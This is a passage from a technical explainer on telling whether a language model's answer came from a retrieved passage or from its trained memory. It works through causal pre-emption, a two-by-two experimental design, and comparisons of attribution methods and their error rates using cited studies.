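Together, the two experiments would separate all three cases. But the experimenter would need a way to remove the memory, and would also have to know which components handle recall and which handle copying. Research on attention heads and feed-forward layers has not separated those roles cleanly.

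The effect of blocking one source also depends on when the other is shut off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) distinguishes early from late pre-emption. In one of its examples of early pre-emption, Billy tells Suzy that he will throw the rock, so she stays at home and can no longer break the window. Similarly, a passage might stop a model from recalling a fact in an early layer. Blocking the copying heads in a later layer would then change the answer, even though removing the passage from the start would not. In late pre-emption, the backup stays ready until the effect has happened, so no single block would change the answer.

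The early case also shows why testing each link in a chain of causes can't establish the whole chain. The answer depends on the copying heads, and the copying heads depend on the passage, but the answer does not depend on the passage. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him and survives by ducking. The boulder caused him to duck, but it did not cause him to survive.

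A third form, trumping pre-emption, affects how to interpret counterfactual swaps. A major and a sergeant both order a corporal to advance, and the corporal always obeys the higher-ranking officer. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that the major's order caused the advance, although nothing interrupted the sergeant's. Suppose a model always recalls its own answer but follows the passage whenever the two differ. On Schaffer's view, the passage is the source of "Canberra" even when the model's memory also gives "Canberra", and getting "Sydney" after swapping it into the passage is good evidence for that. Someone who thinks both orders caused the advance would call the same answer mixed. Observing everything the model did would not settle this dispute.

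### The two-by-two design

In a simple experiment based on Halpern and Pearl's original idea, the experimenter measures the answer's probability in four conditions, with the memory on or off and the passage present or absent. The usual comparison with and without a passage covers only the two conditions in which memory is on. The table adds invented figures for the other two.

| | Neither source | Memory only | Passage only | Both | Passage's share | Memory's share | Interaction |
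|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.86 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The shares are Shapley values, which here means each source's contribution averaged over the two orders in which the sources can be added. In B, the passage raises the probability by 0.94 if it comes first (from 0.01 to 0.95) and by 0.08 if it comes second (from 0.90 to 0.98), for an average of 0.51. Memory raises it by 0.89 if it comes first and by 0.03 if it comes second, for an average of 0.46. The two shares add up to 0.97, the whole rise from 0.01 to 0.98.

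The interaction measures whether the sources overlap or need each other:

interaction = p(both) − p(memory only) − p(passage only) + p(neither).

For B, this is 0.98 − 0.90 − 0.95 + 0.01 = −0.86. A large negative value means the second source adds much less once the first is present. D has a large positive value because the model needs the passage to identify the city and its memory to name it.

B and D have almost the same shares, so an auditor who reported only the shares would miss the main difference between them. Part of B's negative interaction arises because a probability can't exceed 1, but the sign does not depend on this limit. In log-odds, which have no upper limit, the interaction is −5.8 for B and 4.3 for D.

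The shares describe what each source could do, not which one the model used. Suppose the experimenter runs B 100 times with both sources available and gets "Canberra" 98 times. One model might copy the word from the passage in 95 runs and fall back on memory in three of the other five. Another might recall it in 90 runs and fall back on the passage in eight of the other ten. Both models could have the probabilities in the table, and therefore the same nearly equal shares of 0.51 and 0.46, even though 97% of the first model's correct answers would be grounded and 92% of the second model's would be memory-derived.

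The design can still show that the answer was redundant. The experimenter can reuse the same 100 random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices, in every condition. If the model answers correctly with 90 of them from memory alone and with 95 from the passage alone, it must answer correctly both ways with at least 85.

### Switching memory off

It is easy to remove a retrieved passage but much harder to remove the model's memory of a fact, and every known way of removing that memory also changes something else.

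One way is to rename everything the model might recognize. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *SynthWorlds* to test all four conditions. They took connected facts from Wikidata and generated two parallel collections of more than 6,000 documents each, one with real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale. Related names changed together, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The sentences otherwise had the same structure.

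The questions came in pairs too. In one pair, the first question asks who gave his name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born, so the model has to identify Vancouver and then George Vancouver. The second asks the same about the invented Derek Veylan. Models answered both kinds of question with and without retrieved documents. Without documents, they should get almost none of the invented questions right, since they learned nothing about the invented names in training.

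Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as accuracy on the real questions minus accuracy on the invented ones. They also measure how much the gap shrinks when the model can use the documents. This reduction is the interaction with its sign reversed. With B's figures, the gap would shrink by 0.86, from 0.89 without the passage to 0.03 with it. In their experiments, retrieval and other aids reduced but did not eliminate the gap.

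They attribute the remaining gap to knowledge in the weights. That is plausible, but unfamiliar names may also make documents harder to follow, as may have happened in MemoReason. Renaming also doesn't stop the model from using general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors. To apply renaming to B, an experimenter would have to rename Australia in the question, so the "passage only" figure would describe the answer to a different question.

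Using facts from after a model's training avoids the need for invented names, but testing the model on a different fact can't show how it would answer B without its memory. Such questions also become less useful as newer models learn the answers. Gu and colleagues give the example of Musique, a test whose questions models were not supposed to be able to answer without the documents when it came out in 2021. Llama-3.3-70B now has an F1 score of more than 26% on them without any documents. Another test, ToolQA, included mathematics problems that ChatGPT had got wrong in 2023, but newer models may have memorized many of the answers.

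Unlearning and editing let the experimenter keep the original question and passage. Unlearning trains the model further until it stops producing a fact, while editing changes selected weights so that it gives a different answer. But a model that no longer answers "Canberra" may have learned to avoid the word without losing the fact, and might then also avoid copying it from a passage. The experimenter can check for this by asking where a concert took place and supplying a passage that says it was in Canberra. Editing can also create a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. If the edit replaces Canberra with Sydney as the capital, the experiment tests how the model handles that conflict, not how it answers without a memory of the capital.

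The most direct test is to train a second model on data that leaves out the fact. For a well-known fact like B, this would mean removing a huge number of documents, along with much else they say about Australia. Kandpal and colleagues ran into this problem even with a sample of trivia questions. Removing an obscure fact would do less damage, but the original model is also less likely to have learned it. Two models can also differ by chance because training usually starts from random weights, so a careful comparison would need several models trained with the fact and several without.

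Even perfectly removing the memory would not show which source the original model used. If the model still answers correctly without the memory, the passage was enough to produce the answer. But the original model had both sources available and may have recalled the answer from its weights.

### Looking for traces of memory

Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), the method in the May version of *The Attribution Blind Spot*, is meant to detect signs of memory without switching it off. The name comes from psychology, where reality monitoring is the ability to tell what we have perceived from what we have imagined.

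The model processes a prompt once with the passage and once without. At layer ℓ, the experimenter compares the hidden states of the last token in the two runs:

shift = (h_ℓ with passage − h_ℓ without passage) · v_ℓ.

Here v_ℓ is the direction along which this difference varies most across 100 sample passages. A logistic regression then uses the shifts from 10 to 23 layers, and some measures of how the output changed, to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data.

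The researchers tested nine models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages. For each model, they used 250 passages of 128 tokens each and asked it to continue the text. They assumed that the training data included the passages from before March 20, 2017 but not those from after February 1, 2018.

| | AUC on WikiMIA |
|---|---|
| Best likelihood method for each model | 0.55–0.60 |
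| Classifier trained on the document's final hidden state | 0.72–0.83 |
| CRM | 0.71–0.95 |

Likelihood methods use the probabilities a model assigns to a text's tokens to estimate whether the text is familiar. They are a weak baseline for CRM, which has access to the hidden states. The classifier in the middle row also uses a hidden state, but only from a single run on the document. It averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for CRM, but it beat CRM on both Llama models. Comparing two runs helped with the other seven models, but much of the signal was already available from the single run.

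On the same continuation task, Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.778 in the paper's main comparison and 0.957 in a later table. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

A more serious problem is that WikiMIA's two groups come from different periods. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that when a test set is split by date, a classifier can separate the groups without access to the model, by telling older text from newer text. *FiMMIA* (2025) recommends checking for this with a classifier that sees only the data. The classifier's AUC should be about 0.5 if the groups are otherwise alike, but the paper found severe differences between the groups in most of the recent test sets it examined.

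In one control, the CRM researchers chose newer passages on similar topics to the older ones. This changed the AUC by at most 0.058 on the three models they tested, so topic probably explains little of the result. But passages on the same topic can still differ in age.

The labels are uncertain too. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so their developers probably also trained them on Wikipedia text from after February 2018. The paper describes its labels as indicating likely exposure, "not verified inclusion". If a model was trained on both groups, CRM may have learned to recognize older text, or text that appeared more often in the training data.

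Results on other collections are mixed. On BookMIA, which compares passages from books in a known training collection with passages from other books, CRM's AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. On MIMIR, it was between 0.48 and 0.55, which is about chance. The researchers attribute the MIMIR result to its groups coming from different collections of text, which they say hides the effect of training. This explanation is hard to accept, because such differences normally make two groups easier to tell apart. The chance result would make more sense if MIMIR's groups were very similar. In that case, CRM's success on WikiMIA might depend on something other than memory.

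The researchers stress that CRM detects whether a document was probably in the training data and can't show which source produced a particular answer, so even a perfect version would not settle B. A small shift does not prove that the model read the passage, because recall may leave no trace that CRM can detect. The closed-book test is better evidence that a memory exists for B, since the model answers "Canberra" 90% of the time without the passage.

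The researchers call for experiments that force the model to use one source, to provide reliable labels. But experimenters usually do this by making the answer available from only one source, so the experiment no longer resembles the case where both sources have the answer. This makes AttriWiki's figure of 87.1% for answers available from both sources hard to interpret.

### How to label a redundant answer

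An overdetermined answer can be labeled "mixed", meaning that it has no single source. This label is right if the model both copied the answer from the passage and recalled it from memory. In that case, under Halpern's modified definition, the passage and the memory together caused the answer.

Calling the answer mixed is less convincing if the model only copied it from the passage. The passage was then the source, even though the model could have answered from memory. Memory was only an unused backup, like Billy's rock, which would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had not broken it first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nearly everyone counts the pre-empting event, here the copying, as a cause in such cases, although a few philosophers disagree.

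Since we usually can't tell these cases apart, the most accurate label for B is "either source sufficient, route unknown". Two tests can support the first half of this label. The closed-book test shows whether memory was enough. The best available test of the passage is to replace the answer in it with an invented value, which shows whether the model can take an answer from that passage when its memory can't supply one. The route is still unknown because neither test shows what the model did when the sources agreed.

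Whether it matters that we don't know the route depends on why someone is asking. Halpern makes a similar point about the forest fire. If we describe only the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are each part of a cause. If we also describe how the fire started (from the lightning alone, the match alone or both), each becomes a cause in its own right. Halpern considers this a strength of the definition, because a description should include the mechanism only if we care about it.

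Someone who only wants to know the capital of Australia has no reason to care whether "Canberra" came from a document or from the model's memory. A company about to change its refund policy does have a reason to care, but it can prepare without finding out which source its chatbot currently uses. Before publishing the new policy, the company can put it in the chatbot's input and check whether the answers match it.

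## Where do the methods disagree about the same answer, and how can their labels be checked?

The methods mostly agree when only one source could have produced the answer, but their labels can differ when either source was enough or both were needed. The table applies five methods to the four invented answers.

| | A: obscure fact | B: capital, stated in the passage | C: capital, irrelevant passage | D: city of the ceremony |
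|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support check | Supported | Supported | Not supported | Supported only if the checker knows the capital |
| Closed-book test | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Removing the passage | Large effect | Small effect | Small effect | Large effect |
| Swapping the fact | Follows* | Follows* | Nothing to swap | Follows* |
| Probe | Context* | Context* | Memory* | Memory* |

An asterisk marks a verdict that is only expected, based on experiments with other answers. The other verdicts follow from the example itself, with the support verdicts based on the contents of the passages and the closed-book and removal verdicts based on the stated probabilities. Two of the expected verdicts are especially uncertain, because some models would keep "Canberra" after the swap in B, and Brink and colleagues did not test their probe separately on answers like D.

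### Five compatible verdicts on B

An auditor who used only the closed-book test and passage removal would probably conclude that B came from the weights. One who used a support check, a swap and a probe would conclude that it came from the passage, even though all five results can be true of the same model.

The support check compares only the answer and the passage. The closed-book test and removing the passage both show that the model did not need it, and the swap shows that the passage can override the model's memory. Only the probe examines the original run, but its training data contained no answers like B.

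A majority vote would not settle which label is right. The closed-book and removal labels both rest on the 0.90 probability without the passage, so they amount to one piece of evidence. The other three labels all depend, at least partly, on the word "Canberra" being in the passage.

In D, the disagreement is useful because the two methods together point to a mixed answer. Removing the passage has a large effect, which shows that the model needed it. The probe's expected label reflects that "Canberra" is not in the passage, so the word must have come from the weights.

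### How often the tests disagree in practice

Few studies have run several of these methods on the same answers. The broadest recent comparison appears to be *Cited but Unused* by Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026). They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, on factual questions with five retrieved passages each. They chose a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and ran the question again. They labelled an answer as memory if the model repeated the original number and as context if it gave the false one.

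The paper does not report how often each pair of methods agreed, but its figures for Qwen2.5-7B allow one such comparison.

| | Kept the original number after the swap | Followed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Could produce the number without passages | 29 | 191 |
| Could not produce it without passages | 6 | 199 |

If we count a closed-book pass as "memory" and a failure as "context", the two tests gave the same label to 228 of the 425 answers, or 54%. Of the 197 disagreements, 191 were answers like B. In these, the passages contained the number and the model could produce it without them, but the model still followed the edit.

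Abbas and colleagues then measured how well ten other methods predicted the result of the swap. They scored each method by its AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The table leaves out the smallest model, which gave only six memory answers.

| What the methods compare | Number of methods | Range of AUCs over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities with and without passages, at the number itself | 2 | 0.67–0.84 |
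| The same, over a whole sentence or answer | 2 | 0.60–0.75 |
| The effect of removing or isolating passages | 4 | 0.52–0.68 |
| Support from the best-matching passage | 1 | 0.45–0.54 |
| Likelihood margins for memory and evidence (TrustMargin) | 1 | 0.38–0.51 |

Methods that measured similar things gave similar results. Averaging over a sentence weakened the signal, because only one of about a dozen tokens contained the relevant number. Abbas and colleagues also ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 random removals per answer, and its AUC was 0.51, no better than chance.

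Even the best methods mostly detected what the model already knew. Their useful information came from the run without the passages, and probabilities computed with the passages added almost nothing. Among the 220 answers that Qwen2.5-7B could produce closed-book, the AUC of the token-level signal fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Auditors most need a detector for these answers, because the model could have drawn them from either the passages or its weights.

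The support checker scored low in this experiment because it is poor at noticing a wrong date, which is a serious fault in itself. Abbas and colleagues argue instead that support checks cannot work because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That is true of ordinary passages, but here the edit had removed the original number from every passage. None of the 35 memory answers from Qwen2.5-7B appeared in the passage it cited, whereas 96.5% of the cited context answers did, so a simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checker missed the altered number, and three other checkers did little better.

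The comparison also leaves out probes and other methods that read hidden states. It treats the result of the swap as the correct label, so a method could correctly identify the source of the original answer and still be marked wrong because the model behaved differently after the swap.

Other comparisons don't include the model's weights as a possible source. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) compared its own removal method, ARC-JSD, with ContextCite, MIRAGE and a method based on logits. ContextCite with 32 removals needed less computation for contexts of more than 32 sentences, but was less accurate at finding the right sentence. All four methods choose among the sentences in the context, so such a test can't show whether they would detect an answer that came from the weights.

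Disagreement is common in neighbouring fields too. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods for tracing outputs to training documents. Methods gave similar rankings to others of the same type but were poor substitutes for methods of different types. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study of methods that explain a prediction by scoring its inputs, in which the median rank correlations between popular methods were below 0.5. The paper argues that such disagreement reveals a fault only if the methods were meant to compute the same quantity. By that standard, the conflicting results for B don't show that any of the five methods is broken.

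### What could serve as the true label

To measure a method's errors, an experimenter needs answers whose source is already known. One option is to ask about facts that appear only in the passage because they are invented or too recent for the model to have learned. The invented documents in MemoReason serve this purpose. If the model can't guess an invented fact, a correct answer must depend on the passage.

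Another option is to delete the answer from the passage, or supply an irrelevant passage, so that a correct answer must draw on the weights. The rest of the passage may still prompt the model to recall the answer.

An experimenter can also train new facts into a model. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides documents for this purpose that resemble web pages but describe invented events, and questions about those events. A model trained on these documents has a memory that an untrained copy lacks. If the experimenter then gives the trained model one of the documents as a passage, this creates an agreement case in which the experimenter knows what the model's memory contains.

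Knowing what is in a model's memory still doesn't show whether the model used it to answer. This limits what can be concluded from the labels in WMDP-Cyber++, a benchmark of 1,987 cybersecurity questions from *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. The researchers trained three models further on one collection of documents and held back another. They paired each question with three passages from the training collection, labelled "weights", and three from the held-back collection, labelled "context". They then tested whether four attribution methods, including ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, could tell the two kinds apart. All four scored about 50%, with the best reaching only 52%.

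The result shows that the methods can't identify which passages the model had trained on. It doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the methods cannot separate the two sources. All six passages were in the model's input, and the benchmark labels a passage the model had trained on "weights" even if the model read it from the input. If the model read all six and recalled nothing, a perfect detector would label every passage "context" and score exactly 50%.

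The same experiments do show that memory affects attribution scores. After the extra training, each method ranked the same passages differently than before, with agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The methods that score passages by the response's probability also tended to give lower scores, as we would expect if the model now depended on the passages less.

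An experimenter could check a detector by giving the same passage to the trained and untrained copies in pairs like these. If the detector's scores were the same for both copies, it would not be responding to memory. Different scores would show only that it responds to the presence of a memory, which may have played no part in the answer.

So none of the three constructions labels the cases where the documents and the weights give the same answer. When a fact is in only one of them, the label is certain because the other source is missing. When a trained-in fact is also in the documents, the experimenter knows only that the model could have used either source.

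*The Attribution Blind Spot* recommends checking detectors against people's judgements of which source a model relied on, but people see only the text, so their judgements cannot settle which source it used. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, three annotators judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers to edited passages. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label for 83% of the answers that had one. In 15 of the 20 disagreements, the model had given the false number from the passage while objecting that it looked wrong. These answers were automatically labelled as context, but the annotators judged them to be memory. Annotators judging B would have even less evidence, because the text would contain no sign of a second source.

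Some annotation rules settle agreement cases by definition. Under the instructions in *CiteEval* (2025), annotators count a sentence as the model's own knowledge only if they cannot find it in the retrieved passages or reasonably infer it from them or other parts of the text. B would therefore always count as retrieved, even if the model had ignored the passage. This rule is reasonable for evaluating citations, but a detector trained on such labels would learn to recognize whether the text supports an answer rather than whether the model used the passage.

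### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if memory-derived answers are rare. Suppose a detector flags 92% of memory-derived answers (its sensitivity) and leaves 92% of the others unflagged (its specificity), and that 50 of 1,000 answers are memory-derived. The detector flags 46 of those 50 but also 76 of the other 950, so only 46 of its 122 alarms, or 38%, are right.

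The same detector looks much better when memory-derived answers are more common.

| Share of answers that are memory-derived | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | 12% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 15.7% | 68% |
| 50% | 92% |

The 1.2% and 15.7% are the lowest and highest rates that Abbas and colleagues measured in their six models, but in AttriWiki, answers from memory make up about half the examples for Qwen and five-eighths for Llama. A probe could score well on AttriWiki and still raise mostly false alarms in a system where 5% of answers come from memory. For 90% of its alarms to be correct at that rate, a detector with 92% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

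The detector is more reliable when it does not flag an answer. Only four of the 878 unflagged answers are memory-derived. But this is a small improvement on assuming that every answer is grounded, which would be right 95% of the time.

Low base rates cause the same problem in practice. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a detector for temporal conflicts in what models remember. The conflicts occurred in 2% to 7% of cases, so any fixed threshold either missed most of them or produced many false alarms. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, at most 45% of the flags were correct on any model, regardless of the share of answers the detector flagged.

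Whether such a detector is worth using depends on how bad a missed memory-derived answer is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is c times as bad, flagging helps only when the share of alarms that are correct is above 1/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and 25% when a miss is three times as bad. The invented detector, whose alarms are correct 38% of the time, would be worth using if a miss were more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. With misses weighted three times as heavily as false alarms, the detector of Abbas and colleagues reduced the weighted error total by 32% on Qwen2.5-14B, but by no more than 7% on any other model.

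The base rate is hard to establish. Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer 4.6% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years, probably because the more distant dates were easier to reject as false. In an earlier version of the experiment, they changed dates in the passages but not in the passages' titles, and the model's rate was 18.7%. It fell to 8.2% after they corrected the titles.

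These rates also don't apply when the passages agree with what the model remembers. A model could recall most of its answers from memory in those cases and still follow almost every edit to the passages. The share it recalls could be far higher than 5%, and no existing method can measure it.

### What each method needs

The choice of method often depends on what access the experimenter has.

| Method | Access | Extra work for one answer | Suitable answers |
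|---|---|---|---|
| Support check | Answer and passages | One check per claim and passage | Short or long, once split into claims |
| Closed-book test | Ability to send prompts | One run, preferably 20 or more | Short |
| Removing all passages | Token probabilities, or many repeated answers | Two scoring runs | Short, or single statements in a long answer |
| Removing each sentence | Token probabilities | One run per sentence, plus one | As above |
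| ContextCite | Token probabilities | 32 to 256 runs | As above |
| MIRAGE | Open weights | Two scoring runs and one gradient calculation | Short or long |
| Fact swap | Ability to edit the passages | One new answer per edit | Short, with a replaceable fact |
| Probe | Open weights and labelled training data | Almost none after training | Short and factual |
| Changing model components | Open weights | Many runs | Short |

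Long answers are hard to test with swaps because they often contain nothing easy to replace. Abbas and colleagues' method requires a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of the answers to their main questions had such a number, compared with 16.5% of long explanations and 21.8% of answers that listed several items.

Detecting memory is also harder when nobody has marked the suspicious part of the answer. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers instead of only the one they had edited, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The method ranked the right number first in 51% of answers, while random choice would do so in 26%.

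Methods that need token probabilities often can't be used through commercial interfaces. For example, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The document lists token probabilities among the requests that this interface ignores, usually without an error message. The interface also doesn't return Claude's reasoning, though Anthropic's native interface offers summaries of it.

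OpenAI provides token probabilities for some models. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* on its developer forum, a user reports getting them from both models with reasoning switched off, except when the reply had to follow a fixed data format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user could get the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4 mini. According to OpenAI, users can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. If probabilities are still available only with reasoning off, outsiders can't get them from GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra.

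Even where these probabilities are available, they cover only the text the model writes in that run, while forced decoding requires the probability of an existing answer in a run without the passages. For a one-word answer, the 20 most likely tokens will often include the answer's token, but this does not work well for a full sentence.

An experimenter who can't see the model's probabilities can estimate them by running the question many times. A few runs with and without the passage would show the difference in A, between 0.95 and 0.02. The difference in B, between 0.98 and 0.90, is smaller, so the experimenter would need about 135 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one reply per request, so testing one answer this way would take about 270 requests.

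### A testing order for one answer

The following order combines evidence on the separate methods, but no study has tested it as a whole. It starts with the tests that require the fewest resources, and every step except comparing probabilities needs only text access.

1. Choose one claim in the answer. Save the exact input, including document titles, instructions and earlier conversation.
2. Check whether the passages state the claim, imply it only with the help of an outside fact, or have no bearing on it.
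3. Ask the question without the passages at least 20 times, in the user's own wording. Remove any instruction to refuse when there is no evidence.
4. Compare how likely the answer is with the passages, without them, and with irrelevant text of similar length. Use the same instructions each time.
5. Replace the relevant fact everywhere in the input with a plausible alternative and run the question again. Repeat with a different alternative.

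| What the passages contain | Without passages | Effect of removal | After the swap | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Almost never gives the answer | Large | Gives the new fact | Grounded |
| Nothing relevant | Often gives the answer | Small | Nothing to swap | Memory-derived |
| Part of what the claim needs | Almost never gives the answer | Large | Gives a matching answer that is not in the passages | Mixed |
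| The claim | Often gives the answer | Small | Gives the new fact | Cannot be determined |
| The claim | Often gives the answer | Small | Keeps the original | Cannot be determined |
| Any other combination | | | | Cannot be determined without further tests |

Unlike the rule that Abbas and colleagues use, the fifth row does not label such an answer as memory, because the model may have relied on memory only when the edit created a conflict.

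An experimenter who only wants a label can often stop early. If the passages state the claim and the model regularly produces it without them, removing or swapping the passages will not show where the claim came from. A swap is still useful if the documents may change, because it shows whether the answer is likely to change with them. If the weights are open, the experimenter can also record a probe's result as weak evidence, but it should not change the label, because nobody has measured the probe's error rate on answers that both the passages and the weights could supply.

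Based on a single closed-book test, the procedure would label 52% of the answers in the study by Abbas and colleagues "cannot be determined". The original passages contained the number in every answer tested, and Qwen2.5-7B could also produce it without them in 220 of 425 cases.
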